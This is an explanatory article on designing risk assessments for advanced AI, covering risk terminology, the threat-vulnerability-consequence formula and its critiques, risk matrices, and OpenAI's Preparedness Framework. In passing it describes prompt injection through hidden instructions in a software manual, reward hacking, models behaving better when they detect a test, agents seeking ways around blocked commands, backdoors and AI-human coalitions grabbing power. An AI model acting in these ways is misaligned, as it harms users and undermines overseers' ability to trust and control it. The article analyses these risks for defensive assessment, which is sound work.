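# How to Design a Risk Assessment for Advanced AI

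## What a risk assessment is and the three distinctions it needs

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers assess the risks of reactors and aircraft, and banks assess the risks of their lending. AI companies, regulators and researchers now try to do the same for advanced AI, meaning today's most capable AI systems and the more capable ones that may follow. They have less information to work with than engineers do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives two of the reasons. AI has little accident history to count, and developers fit a model's inner workings to data instead of designing them part by part, so nobody has a design from which to predict the model's behaviour.

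A software company might build a coding agent by connecting a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code) to a computer's command line and the internet. The agent can then write and run code, download other people's software and look things up. Whether it is dangerous can't be answered as a single question, because it combines several. What could the agent do, by mistake or in the wrong hands? Who might want to misuse it, and what would enable them to? What could the damage affect? How likely is each of these events in the next year, how bad would it be, and how much of that risk remains once the company has its safeguards in place? Two people can agree on every fact about the agent and still give opposite answers if one is thinking about what it could do and the other about the risk that remains after safeguards.

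Specialists have had the same trouble. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definition and explain it.

### The terms, applied to one agent

Suppose the company lets the agent work in its customer database and gives it an administrator's password.

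A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The agent's ability to run commands on the live database is a hazard because the agent could misread an instruction and delete a table. A *threat* is an actor or event that could exploit a weakness and cause harm. Here it might be a criminal who hides instructions in the manual of a free software package, hoping that some company's agent will follow them. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that lets the hazard or threat do its harm. This agent cannot reliably distinguish the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow, and its password gives it far more access than the job needs. *Exposure* means the people, assets or systems within reach, which here might be the records of 200,000 customers.

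*Likelihood* is the chance that this scenario happens within a stated time, meaning that the criminal's text reaches the agent, the agent acts on it, and the records leave the company. *Severity* is how bad the result would be, measured in money, injuries or whatever else the assessor has decided to count. *Risk* combines what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how severe the result would be.

The company can now withdraw the administrator's password, move the agent to a sealed-off copy of the database, and have an engineer approve every command that touches customer data. The risk that remains after these measures is the *residual risk*. It will not be zero, since an engineer who has to approve three hundred commands a day may well stop reading them.

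Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguished hazard from risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the starting point for much of the later work. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while someone who crosses it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. They expressed this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards, to show that more safeguards reduce a risk but never bring it to zero. They also counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not.

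Risk in this sense depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that other people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said no. Similarly, a company that has never heard of instructions hidden in software manuals will, in good faith, assess its agent as safer than a security researcher would. But Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same assessment, so when two assessments of one system disagree, it makes sense to ask first what one assessor knew that the other did not.

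### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick reduced the subject to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to all three forms a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the coding agent a very short list might look like this. The figures are invented, and the scenarios do not overlap.

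| Scenario | Chance in one year | Damage | Chance of this much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes data, and a backup restores it | 60% | $20,000 | 62.1% |
| Hidden instructions make the agent leak customer records | 2% | $5 million | 2.1% |
| The agent puts malicious code into an update that goes out to every customer | 0.1% | $400 million | 0.1% |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, added from the bottom row up. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against damage the risk curve, and it shows how quickly the cumulative probability falls as damage increases. Without the two probability columns, the table is just a list of scenarios and their damages. Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard this way in a footnote, as the same set with pairs in place of triplets.

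Any such list of scenarios is incomplete. Critics had made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants, because they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered that every alternative to nuclear power has unlisted scenarios too, and they proposed adding a row called "other" with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. This method suits reactors better than AI. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so each year without an unlisted accident adds evidence about that design. But a company may replace the model inside a coding agent within months, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

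The probabilities in the table raise another concern, since nobody has watched a thousand such companies for a year and counted the outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick address this by distinguishing frequency from probability. *Frequency* is what one would count in repeated trials. *Probability* is a degree of confidence, which the available evidence should determine, and it also applies to one-off events. On this view, probability is the tool for handling a shortage of data, but the analyst must state the uncertainty. If the evidence for the bottom row supports only "somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", the assessment should give that range. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition expresses this uncertainty by replacing the single curve with a family of curves.

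### Why one number hides the rare catastrophe

Many assessments reduce the list to an expected loss, which is the sum of each probability multiplied by its damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the formula for a single event as E(d) = p · d. If the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, the expected loss is in euros per year. The three rows in the table above contribute $12,000, $100,000 and $400,000, for a total of $512,000 a year. No year will cost the company $512,000, and nearly four fifths of that figure comes from an event with a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year.

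Expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small failures from a rare catastrophic one. An agent that causes about a hundred failures a year at $10,000 each has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and so does an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single $1 billion failure. Over ten years, the first risk will cost close to $10 million, which the finance department can plan for. The second will very probably cost nothing, but there is about a 1% chance that it costs $1 billion, which would put most companies out of business. Experience is little help in judging whether the second risk is under control, because a system with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of disaster has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a system ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance.

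Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason and preferred "probability *and* consequence". They wrote that a single number "is not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk", though they did not rule out using one. Weighting large losses more heavily and then averaging makes two options easy to compare, but it discards a great deal of information. An average does little harm when losses are small, frequent and easily borne, but the most serious worries about AI concern losses that are large, rare and hard to bear.

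Scores have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a formula from one AI provider's safety policy. The formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability (how hard the hazard is to detect or control) into a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the top score suggests, a rare, hidden catastrophe (1 × 4 × 4) and a frequent, hidden nuisance (4 × 1 × 4) both score 16.

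### The steps, and which of them are the assessment

The usual order of work comes from *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), better known as ISO 31000. It applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It is guidance only, and nobody can be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and is drafting a third.

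A risk assessment begins by setting the scope, context and criteria. For the coding agent, the company writes down which model it is assessing, with which tools and permissions, for which users and over what period. It also decides how it will measure likelihood and damage and how much risk it will accept. ISO says to set these criteria at the start, though they can be revised later. Otherwise, a company could wait for the estimate and set its limit just above it. An AI assessment needs a wide scope. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that assessors must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

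Identification comes next and supplies the scenarios. The assessors find and describe sources of risk, events and consequences, including those outside the organisation's control, such as the criminal's software manual. In the analysis, they work out how likely and how large the consequences are, how well the existing safeguards work, and how much confidence the estimates deserve. ISO warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when their consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases. In the evaluation, the assessors compare the result with the criteria. They may then decide to do nothing more, consider safeguards, analyse further, keep the present safeguards, or reconsider the objectives.

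A risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation. Scoping prepares for the assessment, and treatment acts on its results. In treatment, the organisation can abandon the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less damaging, share the loss through insurance, or knowingly keep the risk. Since a safeguard can fail or bring new risks of its own, the organisation then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, this means that a figure for residual risk comes from a second round of assessment, so a company that assessed its agent only once, before adding safeguards, does not have that figure. Monitoring and review continue throughout the process.

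ISO 31000's definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", needs care with AI because it covers gains as well as losses and leaves open whose objectives count. If the coding agent damages a stranger's website, the company's own objectives may be unaffected. ISO 31000 does ask organisations to take outsiders' views into account, but ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk directly as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority on content. Touzet and colleagues likewise find ISO 31000 less relevant to advanced AI, whose risks fall on society as well as on the developer.

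Kaplan and Garrick thought it was a mistake to ask what level of risk is acceptable. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation; people accept a risk for the benefit that comes with it, and only if they cannot get the same benefit more safely. If the coding agent could do its job just as well without the administrator's password, the risk that comes with the password is unacceptable, however small. A fixed limit would still allow that risk if it were small enough, but it has the advantage that an outsider can check whether the company kept to it.

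Older industries have techniques for carrying out each step. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten of them, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Koessler and Schuett proposed scenario analysis, the fishbone method (working backwards from a harm by asking "why?") and taxonomies of risk for identification. They proposed five techniques for analysis: causal maps; the Delphi technique, which collects and combines expert forecasts; cross-impact analysis, which examines how events change one another's likelihood; bow tie diagrams, which show an event's causes and consequences and the safeguards on either side of it; and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways a system's controls could fail to have their intended effect. They proposed checklists and risk matrices for evaluation. They said that these techniques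 would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies would also need to test their models directly for dangerous abilities.

### Three questions for any assessment of AI

An assessment can follow every one of these steps and still mislead a reader who takes it for an answer to a different question. Three things need settling before anyone relies on it or compares it with another:

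1. Does it measure threat or risk?
2. Over what period?
3. For what kind of system?

Suppose a laboratory reports that its agent broke into 30 of 50 practice servers. That result measures an ability, but we still wouldn't know who would use it, against whom, how often they would succeed outside the laboratory or how much harm they would do. Touzet and colleagues note that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do. They write that capabilities "are sources of risks, not risks themselves". A risk model should use the test score to estimate a likelihood and an amount of harm. They use "threat modelling" to mean the branch of risk modelling that deals with deliberate adversaries, so a document with that title may or may not contain likelihoods, and it is safer to check.

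A probability of harm means little without a time period. Paté-Cornell (2025) includes one in one of her definitions of risk, the probability that a system fails "in a given time frame". A 1% chance of harm per year becomes about 26% over thirty years if nothing changes. Extending a one-year figure this way assumes that conditions such as the models, their users and the safeguards stay the same, but with AI these will change a good deal. Even an excellent assessment of this year's coding agent over the next twelve months may contain no information about the agents of 2040.

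The uses and hazards an assessor can list depend on the kind of system. Narrow AI works on one task or in one domain, however well it performs there, and its intended use is usually clear. General-purpose AI can do many different kinds of task, so no list of its uses can be complete, and the same model poses different hazards when someone connects it to a bank account. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for AI risk predate general-purpose AI and address narrow systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them, though definitions vary. People disagree about when, if ever, such systems will arrive, and someone assessing a future superintelligence has no system to test.

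The three questions are separate and don't form a single scale from narrow systems, present harms and solid measurements to superintelligence, distant catastrophe and guesswork. A program that only proposes new molecules is very narrow, yet someone malicious might use it to find a toxin. A toxin or pathogen made with the help of AI is the first route to catastrophe that Koessler and Schuett mention, and by catastrophe they mean roughly several million deaths. Other narrow systems do everyday harm. Koessler and Schuett note that some facial recognition software discriminates against women and people of colour. General-purpose systems also do everyday harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who already use them for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented.

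The risk of a harm can remain unmeasured even after the harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues describe these criminal uses as well documented but say that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. By contrast, a forecaster who puts a 2% chance on AI killing a million people before 2060 has stated a risk, even if the evidence for the number is thin, because the forecast includes a scenario, a likelihood, a severity and a period.

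## Threat, vulnerability and consequence: the formula used in security

Security analysts have long had to turn threats into risks, because they can't work out how many guards to hire from a list of possible enemies alone. They usually begin by dividing a threat into *capability*, which is the skill, money, tools and access needed to do harm, and *intent*, which is the desire to do it. An assessor who considered only one of these would overestimate some threats. For example, a teenager may want to bring down a power grid but have no idea how, and the grid's engineers know how but almost none of them want to.

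The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, applies this division to computer systems. Assessors start by listing the sources of threat. For an adversary, they rate its capability, its intent and how deliberately it has targeted the organisation. Accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters have no intent, so assessors rate the range of their effects instead. They then list the events each source could cause and the weaknesses that would let those events do harm.

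SP 800-30 divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack (or that an accident happens) and the chance that the attack or accident then does harm. The criminals may be quite likely to plant instructions for the coding agent in a software manual, but much less likely to get any records out. One table in the guide combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that with the size of the impact to give a level of risk, from very low to very high.

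Some methods leave out the threat. CARVER, a method for ranking targets, uses only vulnerability and consequence, which suits firms that have no access to government intelligence. But it overstates the risk from attacks that no likely adversary can carry out.

### Multiplying the three factors

The US Department of Homeland Security has to compare very different targets, such as ports and water plants, and several of the methods used for this rest on one formula:

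Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) defines the factors as the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and the consequence of a successful attack. "Threat" is therefore a probability. The department's lexicon, as adapted in *Analysis of Alternatives for Risk Assessment Methodologies and Tools* (Nachtigal, Fruetel and colleagues, 2013), instead defines a threat as an occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm, without reference to probability.

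The coding agent's 2% yearly chance of leaking customer records, for example, might be the product of a 20% chance of an attack through a software manual and a 10% chance that such an attack succeeds. With damage of $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, as before. Splitting the estimate this way shows which factor each safeguard reduces. A filter that catches hidden instructions lowers vulnerability, while giving the agent access to fewer records lowers the consequence. Outside the department, the American risk standards for the water sector also derive from the formula, according to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*.

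### Where the multiplication goes wrong

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), is the best-known case against the formula. It objects, among other things, that the formula makes no adjustment for factors that rise and fall together. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a good new technique for hiding instructions has spread among criminals. If it has, threat and vulnerability are both 0.9. If it has not, both are 0.1. Each factor averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.25 chance of a successful attack. But the chance is 0.81 if the technique has spread and 0.01 if it has not, which averages 0.41. With $5 million at stake, the company would estimate its expected loss at $1.25 million when it is really $2.05 million.

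The same error can put risks in the wrong order. If a second system's threat and vulnerability are both known to be 0.6, the formula gives it 0.36 and ranks it above the first system, which scores 0.25 but has a true figure of 0.41. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, treat such reversals as enough to disprove the claim that the formula is a useful guide to priorities. The product can also be too high. If defenders strengthen whatever criminals attack most, high threat goes with low vulnerability, and the first system's true figure falls to 0.09. An analyst can correct the error by multiplying threat by vulnerability within each state and then averaging the results, but first has to work out what the states are.

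A defender can't decide where to spend from a ranking of risks alone, even a correct one. The scores measure how large each risk is now, but the defender also needs to know how much a given sum would reduce it. Spending $100,000 might lower a $2 million expected loss by only $50,000, but lower a different expected loss of $500,000 by $400,000. Someone working down the ranking would spend the money on the larger loss and achieve a much smaller reduction. Cox adds that defenders cannot simply sum the scores. If criminals can steal the same customer records through the agent or through an old web server, closing both routes may solve the problem even though closing only one may achieve nothing.

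Cox's remaining objection is that attackers adapt. Nachtigal and colleagues separate *adaptive* risk, from threats that people cause intentionally, from *non-adaptive* risk, from natural and technological hazards. To show why the difference matters, Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. He might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so choose the middle one. The attacks ranked as most likely would then have no chance of happening. An attacker who is unsure of his own judgement might instead copy the defender's top choice, and then any ranking, even a random one, would predict his attack correctly.

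Keeping the analysis secret does not remove the problem. In another of their examples an attacker can strike one of two targets, which could be port cities. Both sides believe at the start that an attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can afford either to cut that to 100,000 at one port or to cut it to 200,000 at both. Since B looks like the attacker's better bet, a conventional analysis puts the whole budget there. The attacker, however, may do some research before he chooses. Their figures give these expected deaths:

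| What the attacker can find out first | Defender protects only B | Defender protects both ports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work (he picks A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, the attacker learns 40% of the time that an attack on B would fail, and attacks A instead, which is unprotected. The defender's beliefs about the ports are the same in all three rows, but the probability of an attack on A is 0 in the top row, 0.4 in the middle and 0.3 at the bottom. Brown and Cox advise a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting both ports. Cox's alternative to the formula is a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence,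 then picks the defence that does best given those responses.

### Risk matrices and their defenders

The last table in SP 800-30 is a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. In a separate 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox showed that such grids can do worse than chance.

Suppose a grid has two rows and two columns, and counts a likelihood as high above 50% and a loss as high above $500,000. It rates a 65% chance of losing $100,000 as medium, because only the likelihood is high, and a 40% chance of losing $350,000 as low, because neither is high. The expected losses are $65,000 and $140,000, so the grid gives the smaller risk the higher rating. If all of a company's risks follow this pattern, with likelihood falling steadily as damage rises, the grid can get every comparison between a medium and a low risk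 wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right. Cox found this problem where frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe, which describes much of what people fear from AI, from everyday scams to catastrophes.

Matrices are popular nonetheless, and Koessler and Schuett include them in their proposals for AI companies. When the evidence supports nothing finer than "likely" or "unlikely", a matrix avoids false precision. It also separates frequent, severe risks from rare, mild ones, so it is reasonable for a first sorting, but it is a poor basis for choosing between a frequent, mild risk and a rare, severe one.

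The multiplication also has defenders. In 2010, Barry Ezell and four colleagues called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox attacked this, and Ezell replied that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the terrorists have. Brown and Cox are right on the logic, but it is harder to establish how often the formula misleads in practice, because serious attacks are too rare to check many rankings against.

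Other analysts keep the three factors but combine them differently. Nachtigal and colleagues write only that risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which allows the factors to depend on one another. In *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007) derive a formula that still resembles the product but gives each term a clear meaning.

### What "threat model" means in AI

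AI researchers took the word "threat" from security and widened it. In security, threat modelling means identifying possible attackers, their motives and the methods they might use (Boise State University, *Module 3*). The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI developers support, describes threat modelling in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a repeated process that includes quantification as well as identification and analysis. It says this process underpins the tests that developers run on their models.

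People who study catastrophic risk often use "threat model" to mean a story of how the catastrophe comes about. *Threat Models (AI)*, by Dougherty and Pfau, gives the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's view that an ideal threat model explains both how people come to build AGI and how that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Such a story may include neither a human attacker nor a probability. Anyone using the formula must therefore first decide what role the AI plays.

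### The AI as tool, as actor and as hazard

When a person uses the AI as a tool, the person supplies the intent and the AI changes their capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a ladder between an actor and the harm. The actor already has some of the rungs, the AI supplies others, and the rungs still missing prevent the harm. An evaluation should measure how much the model changes a credible path to harm. The same model can add almost nothing for an expert and a great deal for a novice who has wanted to attack for years.

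A stronger model may also raise vulnerability by finding weaknesses faster, and raise the consequence by letting one criminal attack thousands of firms. If a single release raises all three factors together, multiplying their separate averages will tend to understate the risk, as in the example with 0.25 and 0.41.

A test score like the one from the practice servers covers only part of the formula. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), choosing the exercise identifies a hazard, and running it partly indicates how often the harmful event could happen. Capability thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also concern what an AI model can do, whereas SaferAI's quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks is meant to put numbers on the attackers and the losses too.

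The AI may also be the actor. Its intent is then hard to assess, since people disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Assessors can use a measured tendency instead of intent, namely how often the system does the harmful thing when it has the opportunity, under stated conditions. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, publishes figures of this kind in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which also tests how people could misuse models and how well safeguards hold. One of its benchmarks covers *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

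An assessor can measure a rate like this without a theory of the model's goals. But the rate depends on the scenarios, and a model that can detect a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The assessor also has to count opportunities. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month would cheat on 80 of them if the jobs resembled the test scenarios, though ordinary jobs may offer less incentive to cheat. Cheating on a task is also very different from breaking into another company's servers, so a low rate of cheating is weak evidence of a low rate of break-ins. For an AI actor, the threat factor therefore has to include its capability, its tendency towards the particular harm, and its number of opportunities.

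The division between adaptive and non-adaptive risk is a poor fit for an AI agent that acts on its own. Nachtigal and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for threats that humans cause intentionally, so such an agent would count as a technological hazard, like a burst pipe. But an agent that finds one command blocked may try another way to finish its task, so Brown and Cox's warnings about attackers who search for a way in apply to it, whether or not it intends anything.

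When the coding agent deletes a table by mistake, no actor is looking for a way around the backups. For accidents like this, "threat" can be the frequency of the mistake, which the company can estimate from its logs, and conventional methods work about as well as they do for machinery. The factors can still be correlated, because copies of a model share its faults. A misreading that is rare on average might happen at a hundred companies on the morning after an update.

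### Does it matter who started it?

Most lists of AI risks separate *misuse*, where people use AI to do harm, from *misalignment*, where an AI pursues harmful ends of its own. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk meant as a provocation, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping this distinction. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful autonomously, and what happens next will look much the same as if the AI had started on its own.

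Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers have to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims resembles detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, because in both cases some rare input makes the model's behaviour change completely.

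For policy, Ngo thinks the kind of actor matters more than whether the actor is human. Releasing a model openly looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists, but it may help defenders if the worry is a state's bioweapons programme, which will have AI in any case. He would have analysts study "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, usually without asking which members are in charge.

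Ngo's case is strong for vulnerability and consequence. A laboratory with poor locks is as vulnerable to an agent acting on its own as to one directed by a person, and a stolen pathogen is as deadly either way. His case is much weaker for the probability of an attack, because the evidence is different. An assessor would estimate the probability of human misuse from how many people want to do the harm, what deters them and how often they have tried, but would estimate that of misalignment from the model's measured tendency and the number of copies running. The remedies also differ. Closing a criminal's account stops that criminal, but if the model itself is at fault, closing one account leaves the same model running in all the others. Ngo's coalitions also leave out the deleted table and ordinary fraud, since neither is a grab for power.

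Some scenarios need both kinds of evidence. For the hidden instructions in the software manual, we need to estimate how likely a criminal is to plant them and how likely the agent is to obey them. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of such attacks. iAfrica reports that the attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates belong under vulnerability and don't measure how many criminals will try. It makes sense to analyse the safeguards and the damage once for both kinds of case, as Ngo would, and to estimate the likelihoods separately.

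### Scoring a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, from November 2026, shows how developers now score one kind of weakness, *jailbreaks* that unlock help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the others measure likelihood.

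| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can set off an automated operation with little effort |
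| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful and should be dealt with under ordinary policies and security ratings. Version 1.0 is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

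In the security formula's terms, the framework mostly rates vulnerability. Its "likelihood" covers how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak. It doesn't cover how many people want to do so, over what period, or what the model is connected to. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than on the technique alone. A top-rated jailbreak may do much less damage through a chatbot with no tools than a lower-rated one does through an agent with an administrator's password.

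Capability gain measures uplift over what attackers can already do with other tools, so the baseline changes as those tools improve. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The score helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to track danger over time. If every model on the market could write the same attack, each new jailbreak that unlocked it would score zero for capability gain, even while the attacks became more common.

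## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face breach

AI developers rate whole models as well as jailbreaks. For models, they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must apply specific safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this the most common approach in the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a prominent example, and one of the dangers it describes occurred in 2026.

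OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with Version 2 on April 15, 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version seems to have appeared by December 2026, so Version 2 is still in force, although OpenAI's practice has gone beyond it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that its most advanced training runs should not continue without structured safety documentation, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

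### From a capability to a decision

OpenAI begins by defining *severe harm*, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Its staff, advised by outside experts, look for abilities of AI models that could lead to harm on that scale. An ability becomes a *Tracked Category* if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three abilities met all five criteria in 2025, and OpenAI wrote a threat model and set two thresholds for each.

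| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offer, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
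| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI must keep a High model under tight security during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. High models in biology and cybersecurity need safeguards against misuse before an outside release. Only those in cybersecurity also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and those in self-improvement need nothing beyond the security controls. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI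 plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, it must halt further development. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. It can add slower studies, such as laboratory work or attacks by human experts. The testers try to bring out everything an adversary could get from the model, so they use its strongest settings, the best supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

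The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own staff. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur in this deployment, the measures against each, the evidence that they work, and an assessment of the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group, though OpenAI's board can reverse it.

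The procedure starts with capability and ends with a judgement about risk, but OpenAI doesn't say how small a risk has to be before safeguards have sufficiently minimised it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises Version 2 for its clearer structure and for covering misalignment during internal use, but objects that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". Two committees could accept every fact in the same Safeguards Report and reach different decisions while both following the framework.

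### What the five criteria leave out

Suppose chatbots persuade a small share of parents not to vaccinate their children, and five thousand children die of measles over fifteen years as a result. OpenAI would probably not track the chatbots' ability to persuade, even though that many deaths would count as severe harm and it is easy to describe how they would happen.

A risk is *measurable* only if a test of the model closely tracks the potential for harm, and no test before release can measure a rumour's spread through a population over fifteen years. To be *net new*, the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of actor. Rumours about vaccines are much older than chatbots, so someone would have to show that AI had changed their scale. The deaths are not *instantaneous*, nor are they *irremediable*, since a health campaign could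 still reverse the trend, although such a campaign might never be funded.

*Plausible* only requires that somebody can identify a causal pathway to the harm, although the word suggests a judgement of likelihood. A pathway with a 1-in-10 chance and one with a 1-in-10-million chance both meet the criterion, but one that nobody has thought of does not. *Severe* excludes harms that are large only in total. If AI-written scams cost ten million people $2,000 each, the $20 billion loss would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

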